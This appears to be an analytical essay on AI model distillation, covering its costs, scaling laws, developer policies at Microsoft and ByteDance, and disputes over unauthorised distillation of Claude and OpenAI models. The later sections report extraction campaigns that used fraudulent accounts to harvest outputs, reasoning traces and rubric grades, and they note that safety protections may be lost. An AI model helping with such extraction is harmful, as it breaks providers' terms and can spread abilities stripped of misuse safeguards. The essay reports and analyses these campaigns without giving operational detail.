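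Sequoia Capital's essay adds that all the leading laboratories themselves trained on large amounts of openly available data. This is a good reply to an owner who objects to anyone learning from its work, but a weaker one to an owner who objects to a broken contract, because a paying customer has accepted terms that the reader of a public web page usually has not. The tradition of building on earlier knowledge supports a right to learn from what others make available, but it does not oblige a company to sell its model's outputs to competitors as training data.

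### What it costs to search for solutions

A weak model has to generate many tokens to solve hard problems by trial and error. Suppose a base model solves a hard mathematics problem once in 1,000 attempts and writes 10,000 tokens each time. It needs 10 million tokens, on average, to find one correct solution, while a teacher that solves the problem half the time with attempts of the same length needs 20,000.

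Failed attempts also teach the model very little. Group Relative Policy Optimization, the RL algorithm that compares several attempts at the same prompt, makes no update when all the attempts receive the same reward. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $n$ attempts contains at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a model succeeds on 0.1% of its attempts and each group has 16 attempts, only 1.6% of groups contain a success. If a cold start on a teacher's solutions raises the success rate to 10%, 81% of groups do. The same RL budget then produces about fifty times as many useful groups. The benefit is much smaller when the student already solves a fair share of the problems, so the argument is strongest for new developers and for abilities that a base model barely has.

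### When distilling beats ordinary training

Saving on search does not guarantee that distillation is the cheaper route overall. A team led from Apple studied the question for pre-training. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from their teachers' full probabilities. The team then fitted a formula for how well a student will do:

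$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1 + \left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde{L}_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha'}} + \frac{B}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

$L_S$ and $L_T$ are the student's and the teacher's losses when predicting the next token of real text, so lower is better. The student has $N_S$ parameters and trains on $D_S$ tokens. $\tilde{L}_S$ is the loss the same student would reach with ordinary training on the same amount of text. The other symbols are positive constants the team estimated from its experiments. The formula matched the measured losses to within about 1%, including the losses of models stronger than those used to fit it.

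The last factor shrinks as the student grows or trains for longer, which brings the student's loss closer to the teacher's. The middle factors move the two losses apart as the teacher improves relative to the student, because the teacher's probabilities become harder to imitate. Past a certain point, a better teacher produces a worse student, an effect researchers call the capacity gap. The strongest available model may therefore not be the best teacher for a small student. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss.

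To compare distillation with ordinary training, Busbridge and colleagues also counted the computation:

$$C \approx 3F(N_S)D_S + F(N_T)\left(\delta_{\text{score}} D_S + 3\,\delta_{\text{train}} D_T\right)$$

$F(N)$ is the number of operations that a model with $N$ parameters needs to process one token, roughly $2N$. The teacher has $N_T$ parameters and trained on $D_T$ tokens. Each $\delta$ is 1 if the developer has to supply the compute for that part of the teacher's work and 0 otherwise.

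Take a student with 3 billion parameters that trains on 100 billion tokens, and a teacher with 12 billion parameters that trained on 240 billion. The formula gives these totals:

| Situation | Operations ($10^{21}$) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no teacher | 1.8 |
| Existing teacher, probabilities already stored | 1.8 |
| Existing teacher, developer pays to run it | 4.2 |
| Developer trains the teacher and shares it among ten students | 5.9 per student |
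| Developer trains the teacher for this student alone | 21.5 |

A developer that runs an existing teacher to distill on 100 billion tokens could instead use the same computation for ordinary training on 233 billion tokens. Distillation is worthwhile only if the teacher's probabilities are more useful than the extra text.

Busbridge and colleagues found that when a teacher already exists, distillation produces a better student than ordinary training up to a certain amount of data or computation, and this threshold rises with the size of the student. Beyond the threshold, ordinary training catches up, and with enough data it does better unless the teacher is the best possible one for that student. When the developer must also train the teacher and wants only one student, ordinary training always gives a lower loss for the same total computation. Training a teacher can still be worthwhile if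 the developer will distil it into a family of models or also serve it to customers.

These results support the premise that distillation makes more economic sense when a teacher already exists. But the experiments did not cover fine-tuning on written answers or RL, and a lower loss on web text does not necessarily mean better reasoning. The results are most relevant to developers who distil their own models or open-weight ones during pre-training.

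### The price of a million answers

The main expense in fine-tuning on written answers is generating them. The table gives the cost of a million answers at two illustrative prices, a low one that might apply to an open-weight teacher and a higher one for a strong closed model. It excludes the much smaller cost of processing the prompts.

| Tokens per answer | Total tokens | At $2 per million tokens | At $10 per million tokens |
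|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2 billion | $4,000 | $20,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 billion | $20,000 | $100,000 |
| 30,000 | 30 billion | $60,000 | $300,000 |

Training the student on the answers adds little to the cost. An eight-billion-parameter student would need about 330 GPU hours to process 10 billion tokens once, assuming each chip performs 400 trillion operations per second. At an assumed $2 per GPU hour, that is less than $700. Discarding bad answers can add much more, because keeping only one in four quadruples the cost of generating the same amount of training data.

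In the Qwen3 comparison, Alibaba reported using 17,920 GPU hours for RL on an eight-billion-parameter model, which would cost about $36,000 at the same rate. Buying a million answers of 10,000 tokens each would cost as much if the teacher's price were about $3.60 per million tokens, and more if the price were higher.

This is less favourable to distillation than its supporters suggest, but the two costs are not directly comparable. Alibaba's RL run started from a model that had already learned from a teacher's text, so the $36,000 excludes the cost of getting a raw base model to that point. The answers also cost the same whatever the student's size, whereas RL on a model with five times as many active parameters takes about five times the computation for the same attempts. A developer can reuse the answers for several students, and pays nothing for them if somebody has already published a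 suitable set. On-policy distillation, which requires access to the teacher's probabilities, was cheaper still in Alibaba's test, at about $3,600.

The saving is therefore large for a developer that has an open-weight teacher, plans several models or is training a big one. A developer training a single small student on the outputs of an expensive closed teacher may save nothing.

### Inkling and other disclosed cases

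Thinking Machines Lab has disclosed how it used an outside teacher lawfully. In July 2026 it released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active for each token. It pre-trained Inkling from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. To "bootstrap" post-training, it then fine-tuned the model on synthetic data from open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Sequoia Capital's essay contrasts this legal route with fine-tuning on GPT or Claude outputs, which their owners prohibit.

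The company reports that this first fine-tuning used a small fraction of the compute and that most went to RL. Inkling made more than 30 million attempts at tasks during RL, and its score on reasoning tests kept rising, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of training. If an attempt averaged 10,000 tokens, the model wrote about 300 billion tokens during RL, thirty times as many as in the million-answer example. The fine-tuning data may still have mattered more than its share of compute suggests, because a model that rarely succeeds learns little from RL.

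The finished model performs at about the level of its teacher, and on some tasks well above it:

| Test | Inkling | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 97.1% | 95.8% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 87.2% | 87.9% | 91.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 46.0% | 50.2% | 54.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 77.6% | 76.8% | 80.2% |
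| Terminal Bench 2.1 (work at a command line) | 63.8% | 51.3% | 71.3% |
| MCP Atlas (using software tools) | 74.1% | 64.0% | 68.1% |

Thinking Machines took some of the scores from other developers and outside testers, so small differences mean little. Inkling also handles audio, an ability that the company trained from scratch. Evidently, a student that is first fine-tuned on a teacher's text can still outperform that teacher later. But Kimi K2.6, the teacher's successor, beat Inkling on four of the six tests.

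Inkling also illustrates the argument for releasing a usable model early. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines is concentrating on customisation instead of trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks. Customers could fine-tune Inkling on the company's Tinker service from the day of release, while stronger successors were already in training. However, Inkling is the company's first model, so its launch cannot show whether customers' use will improve the next one. This premise has the least evidence of the four.

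In a more contentious case, Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that his company xAI had, to some extent, distilled OpenAI's models, as reported in Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026). According to WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI's Models*, he first answered that AI companies generally do this. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether that meant yes, he replied "Partly." He added that using other AIs to validate one's own is standard practice.

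Musk's testimony is good evidence that a leading American developer used a rival's outputs. It is much weaker evidence about the rest of the industry, since he named no other company and had a reason to present xAI's conduct as normal. It also leaves the extent of the practice unclear, because validating a model against a rival's answers may involve no training on them.

### Dependence on the teacher

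Critics object that a team that trains on the outputs of someone else's model comes to depend on that model. The team gets the results of the teacher's search without learning how to conduct one, and when the teacher's owner moves ahead, the team has to wait for the next release.

Sequoia Capital, which favours distillation, shares this worry about Western developers relying on Chinese models. It cites an estimate that Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 1% of new adaptations of open models in January 2024 and 69% by February 2026. If Chinese developers stopped publishing models, companies could keep using the ones they had downloaded, but their products would gradually fall behind. Its essay also cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities have discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models, although they have announced no policy.

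Supporters can answer that a teacher is most useful at the start and that a team can do the rest itself. Thinking Machines had to build its own pre-training and large-scale RL to produce Inkling, and it keeps both whatever Moonshot does next. The company recommends a smaller version, Inkling-Small, for grading and generating synthetic data for other models, and it could now use either model as the initial teacher for its next generation.

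Sequoia Capital proposes that American laboratories sell approved Western and allied companies the right to train on their models' outputs. The laboratories could offer models somewhat behind their newest, meter and audit how buyers use them, and withhold the most sensitive biological and cyber capabilities. This would reduce reliance on Chinese releases, but buyers would depend on American owners, who could raise prices or refuse to renew.

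The way a team uses its teacher determines how serious the dependence is. A developer that returns to an outside model for every new ability can advance only as fast as that model's owner allows. One that uses it for a cold start and invests in its own RL takes a smaller risk, especially if it holds the teacher's weights. Inkling's first release is consistent with the second approach, and its successors will show whether Thinking Machines can keep improving without another outside teacher.

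## The case for training without an outside teacher

Developers who decline an outside teacher think that a team learns how to build its next model by doing the search behind a strong model itself. Supporters of distillation see that search as a cost a newcomer can skip, but these developers think skipping it saves money once and costs more later. Microsoft and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, have both taken this position. They object to learning from other companies' models, but Microsoft distils freely from its own.

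### Microsoft's principles

In June 2026, Microsoft's AI division announced MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model it built without third-party distillation. The first design principle in its technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), is that capabilities should be "learned, not inherited". The company concedes that imitation is faster, but argues that imitated abilities lack the steerability and robustness a model needs for long "climbs", Microsoft's term for RL runs that keep improving a model over thousands of steps.

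Microsoft AI's announcement, *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026), argues that a model that learns by imitation stays bound by its teacher's design and handles unfamiliar problems poorly. The company also wants to know where its data came from, because a developer that cannot account for what shaped a model cannot fully understand it or credibly improve it. Finally, the company wants to control the whole process, from the chips to the RL software.

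Microsoft also uses these principles to market its models. In the launch keynote, Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), the company told developers that "zero distillation" gave the model a data lineage they could trust, and then presented a service that tunes its models for individual customers. The phrase meant no distillation from outside teachers, since the finished model learned from three in-house specialists. Microsoft does not ask others to follow its example, and in July it signed the open letter that defended distillation as a widely used technique.

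### How ByteDance's policy became known

In early August 2026, the American technology news site The Information reported on a July meeting of Seed, ByteDance's AI research team, citing two employees. According to a Chinese summary by 杨 (2026), *消息称张一鸣反对通过蒸馏手段来提升字节 AI 模型能力*, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company would not use distillation as a shortcut, even if it fell behind Chinese competitors for now. He said the company should give up some short-term gains for longer-term goals, but did not explain what those goals were. In *张一鸣：字节seed不会依赖AI蒸馏技术改进模型*, Beijing News reporter 罗 (2026) published similar remarks on 6 August from a source inside the company. In that account, Zhang opposed using other people's outputs to gain a temporary place on a leaderboard.

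ByteDance confirmed the policy on 3 December, when Zhu Wenjia, a manager in charge of post-training at Seed, explained it in a speech. Seed published the text, which 王 (2026) reproduces in *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！*. Zhu said distillation would be the easiest way to release a fairly strong model within months, but that Seed had discussed it and decided against it.

There is good evidence that ByteDance's leaders have adopted the policy, but much less about its scope. TechNode, which covers Chinese technology, pointed out that the August report did not describe a companywide ban on every form of distillation. Sunil (2026), in *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming says company won't rely on AI distillation*, adds that ByteDance had not explained how it would enforce the policy, or whether it covers synthetic data from the company's own smaller models. Outsiders would find compliance hard to verify. ByteDance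 is not among the several Chinese developers that Anthropic has accused of distilling its Claude models, but a model's owner may not detect every case.

The employees' accounts suggest that the policy has a drawback. They told The Information that Seed had long debated whether to start distilling, and that the debate intensified whenever a strong Chinese open model came out. Some saw the refusal to distill as one reason ByteDance's language models trailed those of other Chinese laboratories.

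ByteDance also stands to benefit from its position. 杨 describes it as the only major Chinese AI company whose language models are almost all proprietary, so it has more to lose than its rivals if everyone distils freely. The policy also gives the company a flattering explanation for a lag that Zhu admits.

### Does a teacher limit how far a student can go?

Zhu said that a developer who takes shortcuts now may find it hard to approach the upper limit of intelligence. Microsoft implied something similar in its remark about long climbs. Either claim holds only if starting from a teacher's text does harm that lasts through all later training.

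Imitation alone does have a limit. A student that only reproduces its teacher's answers has no way to learn solutions that the teacher lacks, although filtering out bad answers can raise it above the teacher's average. RL removes this limit because the reward can come from a software test or a known answer instead of the teacher. A model that first learned from an outside teacher can evidently still improve for a long time through RL. Inkling, for instance, overtook its teacher Kimi K2.5 on several tests, and its steady gains during RL resemble the climb that Microsoft describes.

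Microsoft AI's own training also depended on student models surpassing their teachers. When an RL run collapsed or a better base model became available, the company fine-tuned a new model on answers from the earlier run, then resumed RL. It found that about a million reasoning traces were enough for the new model to match the old one.

The same experiments point to a subtler limit. Much larger sets of traces brought little benefit and risked narrowing the range of answers the student would try, which leaves RL little room to explore. An invented example shows why this matters. Two students each solve 30% of a set of problems on average. Student A has a 30% chance on every problem, while student B always solves the same 30% and always fails the rest. If each student makes 16 attempts at a problem, the chance that A's attempts include both successes and failures is

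$$1 - 0.3^{16} - 0.7^{16} \approx 99.7\%$$

Two models, A and B, can have the same score but differ in how much they can gain from RL that compares attempts at the same problem. Almost every group of A's attempts includes both successes and failures, so RL has something to reinforce. B's attempts at a problem all succeed or all fail, so this kind of RL cannot improve it. Too much imitation of a teacher may make a student more like B.

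Microsoft's students did worse in later RL when all their traces came from the teacher's final version than when the traces came from a range of strong versions, possibly because the range gave them more varied examples. Customers who query a commercial model can normally use only finished versions, which could put third-party distillation at a disadvantage, but they can mix text from several teachers or use less of it. The remaining limit seems to depend on how much a student imitates and how varied its examples are, and a developer with an in-house teacher can also misjudge both.

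A direct test would fine-tune one of two copies of a base model on an outside teacher's text, then give both copies the same long RL run. Microsoft and Zhu state their principles without citing such a comparison. Even when RL follows distillation, no teacher can supply an ability that no model has yet, so a developer that wants to lead must at some point search for new abilities itself.

### What a team learns by doing the work

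Zhu is more concerned about distillation's effect on the team. He said that adding a few trillion tokens of high-quality distilled data in post-training quickly makes a model much better, but that the team can then no longer tell how good its pre-training was. Suppose a new data recipe raises a base model's score from 40% to 46%, but the old and new models both score 75% after fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions. A team that looks only at the final scores would see no gain from the recipe and might drop it.

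The team also misses the chance to learn how to make such data. 邓 and 张 (2026), in *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线*, report Zhu's point that a team gains no method or experience from distilled data if it does not know how the data was made. He considers the skill of making it important. Citing industry estimates, he said that leading laboratories may pre-train on nearly 200 trillion tokens, at least half of them synthetic, and that producing 100 trillion usable tokens may require generating 1,000 trillion.

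However, a team can avoid the masking problem by testing its models before it adds any distilled data. Microsoft AI judges its base models, before any post-training, by how well they predict text held back from training. One experiment compared a data mixture heavy in science and mathematics with one heavy in code. The science-heavy mixture did better on scientific text in smaller models and early in the large runs, but the code-heavy mixture overtook it midway through those runs. Distilled data in post-training could not have hidden this result, because the models were measured before that stage. Zhu's warning applies more strongly when a teacher's text enters pre-training itself, or when a team under pressure to release a model tests only the finished version.

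### Control over the model's behaviour

Microsoft's claim about steerability depends on two assumptions, that a student picks up its teacher's habits along with its skills and that the developer then has trouble removing them. The first is plausible, because a student that trains on another assistant's answers also trains on its refusals, tone and formatting. Microsoft has firm preferences about all three. It treats an unnecessary refusal as a defect, just as it does an unsafe answer, and its style guide rules out flattering introductions and emojis as list headings. It used only human judgements to train the reward model that helps enforce such preferences.

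It is less clear that habits from a teacher are hard to remove. If RL can give a raw model the behavior a company wants, it can probably change the behavior of a distilled one, and a developer can delete unwanted refusals from the teacher's answers before training. The control argument is more convincing for habits that nobody thinks to look for, including traits that a student may pick up from text that doesn't visibly show them.

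### Knowing where the data came from

Training on text from another company's model makes it harder to give businesses that build on the new model some assurance that nobody will later challenge its data. It also makes it harder for developers to trace odd behaviour to a source. The text's origins include whatever the teacher trained on, which the teacher's owner may not disclose.

Microsoft used no model-written text in pre-training, tried to remove such text from the material it collected, and excluded sites such as Hugging Face, where developers share datasets. But the keynote called the data lineage "commercially licenced", whereas Microsoft AI describes a mixture of licensed and publicly available material in the technical report, some of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The company keeps the full list of datasets and suppliers secret, partly for legal and competitive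 reasons, so customers cannot check its description of the data.

Even with a complete list of the training data, it is very hard to work out which of 30 trillion tokens produced a particular behaviour. Distilled data is easier to document in one respect, because the developer can record which model wrote each example and what prompt it was given.

### Legal and political exposure

A developer that never trains on a closed model's outputs cannot break terms that forbid doing so. But this is an argument only against unauthorised distillation. Thinking Machines avoided the problem by using open-weight teachers for Inkling. Training without a teacher still carries legal risk, since using public web pages and code as training data raises copyright questions.

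ByteDance faces a more political risk. According to Sunil, people familiar with the matter said that the company's complicated relationship with the US government over TikTok partly influenced its decision. The head of the White House science office has publicly accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model to build Kimi K3, and a similar accusation could hurt ByteDance more than it would hurt a company without a comparable American business. A simple rule against distillation is easier for ByteDance to defend than a record of which teacher models it had permission to use.

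### Dependence on a rival

A developer that relies on an outside teacher needs the teacher's outputs to remain available and useful. Zhu doubts they will, because he expects models to do more of their reasoning in latent space (internal numerical states instead of words), which would make the traces outsiders can obtain stranger and less valuable.

ByteDance is working in this direction. In 2025 it released Ouro, a set of small models that run text through the same layers several times, and it later developed an architecture that reuses internal states so that a model loses less information when it reasons in words. 邓 and 张 mention reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has an architecture similar to Ouro's. If Zhu is right, fine-tuning on reasoning traces will become less useful. But a teacher could still supply final answers, working code and grades, and the owner of an open-weight teacher cannot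 withdraw copies that others have already downloaded.

Training without an outside teacher is also expensive. 邓 and 张 cite a May Bloomberg report that ByteDance was considering raising its 2026 capital spending to $70 billion. Even so, Zhu conceded that the company might pay heavily for the attempt and still not reach the lead. A startup that refuses every outside teacher may never have a competitive model.

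### Variety among models

Distillation might also make models more alike. If many developers use the same few teachers, their models may share the same blind spots, and checking one model's answer against another's would catch fewer mistakes. Suppose three models each get 10% of questions wrong. All three would get 0.1% of questions wrong together if their errors were independent, but 10% if they had copied all their errors from one teacher.

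This argument holds only if models trained without outside teachers differ in ways that matter, and they may not differ much. Developers train on overlapping parts of the web and borrow one another's published methods. MAI-Thinking-1 itself uses OpenAI's tokenizer, an attention design from Google's Gemma 3 and a modified version of Group Relative Policy Optimization, which DeepSeek's researchers introduced. A student that learns from several unrelated teachers might even make less typical errors than a model with no outside teacher. The benefits of variety also go mostly to users and society, so a developer has little commercial reason to pay for it.

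## The case for stopping unauthorised distillation

Microsoft and ByteDance restrict only their own training. Anthropic, OpenAI and the White House want companies and governments to act together to stop other developers from training on closed models without permission. They do not object to all distillation. The Frontier Model Forum counts it as authorised when it happens within one company or under an open model's permissive licence. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science office, as saying that legitimate distillation plays "a vital role" in open innovation.

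### Costs, chips and safeguards

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that a competitor can use another company's outputs to acquire powerful abilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, an essay in favour of sanctions, explains that American laboratories spend billions on training and try to recover the money through subscriptions and API fees. Those fees are harder to charge when a rival trains on the laboratories' outputs and then gives its own model away.

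A stronger model's outputs are cheap. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, 16 million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $320,000, while Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars. The gap between the two figures overstates the saving, because the buyer still needs a base model and has to do its own reinforcement learning.

Kratsios made a more limited claim in the White House memorandum of April 2026. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that he conceded foreign developers cannot replicate the full capabilities of American models by distilling them. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, he was concerned that their products appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. Customers who choose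 by benchmark scores might then buy the weaker model.

The second argument is that distillation weakens export controls on chips. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China so that Chinese developers have less computing power. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the American share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74% and China's at 14%. A teacher model's answers contain some of what it learned through training on such chips, so a developer who trains on those answers gets part of the benefit of chips it cannot buy. Anthropic adds that officials who don't know about the distillation may see strong Chinese models and wrongly conclude that export controls have failed.

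Anthropic also argues that distilling at scale requires advanced chips, so the controls limit distillation too. This is in tension with its first point, because the more computing power distillation needs, the less it helps a developer get around a chip shortage. Both points can be partly true, since fine-tuning on a teacher's answers takes little computation but the later RL takes a great deal. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a policy memo from an American research institute, urges the government to address distillation and chip access together.

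The third argument is about safety. American companies try to prevent their models from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and Anthropic thinks a model built through illicit distillation is unlikely to keep those protections. If its developer publishes the weights, anyone can use the unprotected abilities. The Frontier Model Forum is particularly concerned about programming, where a student might learn to write and run code well but acquire little of the teacher's safety training. Kratsios went further in his memorandum, writing that distillation lets foreign developers "deliberately strip security protocols" from models. A model may be equally dangerous whether its developer removed a safeguard on purpose or failed to reproduce it, but the charge of intent needs separate evidence.

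Just Security also warns of military use, citing the Jamestown Foundation, which found dozens of Chinese military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek models. The contracts show that China's armed forces want DeepSeek's technology, but not how much of it came from American models. An open-weight model with dangerous abilities and no safeguards would be a threat even if it weren't distilled, so the safety argument supports rules for all such models at least as well as it supports rules against distillation.

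### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported

The public accusations began after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. According to Just Security, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

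OpenAI complained to the House Select Committee on China in a letter of 12 February 2026. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused DeepSeek of continuing efforts to "free-ride on the capabilities" of American laboratories and of using the results to train the next generation of R1. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs automatically for distillation.

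Eleven days later, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had together exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This broke Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China.

| Developer | Exchanges | What it sought from Claude | Anthropic's basis for naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades against rubrics, censorship-safe answers to political questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
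| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use in multi-step tasks, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use in multi-step tasks | Request metadata, infrastructure and timing that matched its product plans |

DeepSeek and Moonshot also tried to obtain Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which would produce reasoning traces for fine-tuning. The rubric grading would have let DeepSeek use Claude as a reward model for its own RL.

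Anthropic can count requests to its own service, and it states that in some cases other companies saw the same actors on their platforms. But it published only totals and a description of its methods, not the records behind them, so outsiders cannot check the attributions. It also could not see what the developers did with the answers. Its best evidence on that point concerns MiniMax, which Anthropic caught before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A company comparing products might also try a rival's new model immediately, but it would not need the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to MiniMax.

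It is hard to tell from the number of exchanges how much training data they provided. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert puts typical fine-tuning sets at around a million prompts. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were few by that standard, and he thinks they probably went into starting an internal model or a small experiment. MiniMax's 13 million would be enough for many such sets if each exchange were a separate example, but a model may need dozens of exchanges to finish one programming task. At 40 exchanges per task, 13 million would yield 325,000 worked examples.

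Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, which Johnson puts at 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks through 25,000 fraudulent accounts. That is nearly 700,000 exchanges a day, and the total exceeds that of the three earlier campaigns combined. Piyush Sharma, who runs the security company Tuskira, told Johnson that with such a volume "the goal was clearly replication". Casual use or ordinary testing is implausible at that scale, but we can't tell from the volume which Alibaba model, if any, was trained on the answers.

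Other American companies have made similar complaints. Google's security researchers described attempts to extract abilities from Gemini, and Yusuf Mahmood listed Google and xAI among the accusers when he testified to the House committee in April. xAI's complaint is awkward because Elon Musk has testified that the company partly distilled OpenAI's models.

### The US government's charges

Kratsios's April memorandum turned the companies' complaint into official policy. PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reports that he promised to work with American companies to identify distillation campaigns. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* notes that he cited information the government had. It adds that a House committee had advanced a sanctions bill the day before.

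US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July that collecting American models' outputs could in some cases amount to theft of intellectual property, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation. The Chinese side replied that distillation is a standard technique. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side said it was open to acting where theft had occurred but made no concrete commitments.

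In September, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of aggressive, targeted distillation on an industrial scale. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its AI models.

Reuters also provides the best evidence that does not come from an accuser. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into industry. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They built 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4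 and GPT-4o in 2025 to write and refine multilingual training material for smaller Qwen models.

These records show that Chinese researchers train models on the outputs of American models and publish that they do so. They cannot confirm Anthropic's account of fraudulent access, and a set of 10,750 examples is tiny compared with the campaigns Anthropic alleges. Reuters also found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation in general but do not instruct companies to distil American models.

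### The dispute over Kimi K3

The most specific government charge came on 22 July 2026, when Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. He said Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation of American models, and accused it of using restricted Nvidia servers. Within hours, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to use sanctions and the Entity List, which restricts foreign organisations' access to US technology, according to 科技日报's *正听* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese science ministry's newspaper. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the alleged distillation "a heist".

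Kratsios published no evidence. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, points out that Kratsios did not show that any of Fable's outputs had gone into Kimi K3, and Johnson adds that he did not explain how the government knew. Kratsios's reference to an internal platform may rest on intelligence that the government does not want to disclose, but outsiders cannot assess it.

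Critics therefore looked at the release dates. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the dates for its model, and Lambert's launch review, *Kimi K3*, gives the date for Moonshot's.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends it for all users after the US government applies export controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |
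| 16 July | Moonshot announces Kimi K3 |

In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports Moonshot employee Randy Xian's joke that the company must have trained a new frontier model in just 15 days. Xian left out the three days in June. Kratsios's claim also doesn't require the whole model to have been trained in that time, since Moonshot could have pre-trained Kimi K3 long before and used Fable only near the end.

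Lambert makes a stronger version of the objection. He thinks Fable 5 "likely had no impact" as a teacher because distillation mostly helps in mid-training and early fine-tuning. After those stages, developers generate and filter more data and run extensive RL. Moonshot also had to merge the abilities of nine in-house teachers into the final model. If it collected Fable 5's answers in July, it would have had about two weeks to do all this.

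The June release leaves slightly more room for doubt. At the pace Anthropic alleged for Alibaba, a developer could have collected about two million exchanges in three days and then had nearly five weeks to use them. That would still be very tight for such a large model, and Moonshot would have had to be ready to collect exchanges on the day Fable appeared.

Moonshot might instead have used Fable to grade attempts during RL, which continues until late in training. The technology analyst Ben Thompson has argued that Chinese laboratories use strong American models in this way. Lambert and Brand, in *Open models recap*, reply that a large RL run involves millions of attempts, so grading them with Fable would be far too slow and expensive. Fable would have to read about 230,000 tokens per second to grade an RL run as large as Inkling's (roughly 300 billion tokens) in 15 days. Moonshot could have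 had Fable grade a small sample, but this would probably have had little effect.

The evidence that Moonshot used earlier Claude models is stronger. Anthropic had already attributed 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to the company in February, and Kimi K3 still answers to the name "Claude", according to the commentator mtslive in *Moonshot's Red Queen*. Lambert explains that models pick up such habits when they are trained to predict the next token in another model's text. The name is only circumstantial evidence, because conversations with Claude also circulate on the web, and it does not show that Fable was the source. Lambert and Brand nevertheless accept that Chinese laboratories get some of their fine-tuning data from models such as Claude Opus.

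Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3 is a distilled copy. The Chinese news report *Kimi K3* quotes Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's corporate business, as crediting original changes to the model's architecture. It also reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised Moonshot for releasing the weights, acknowledged that distillation could not account for the model's performance. Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) compares the accusation to claiming that a pupil got top marks by copying homework, and cites Moonshot's technical report, which describes a roughly 2.5-fold improvement in scaling efficiency over Kimi K2.

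These replies convincingly rebut the idea that Moonshot simply copied an American model. They do not rule out some use of Claude's outputs, because a better architecture helps a model learn more from its training data, whatever its source. Moonshot probably did train on text from earlier Claude models, but the charge that it built Kimi K3 by distilling Fable is unproven and fits the dates poorly.

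### Are the accusers in a position to complain?

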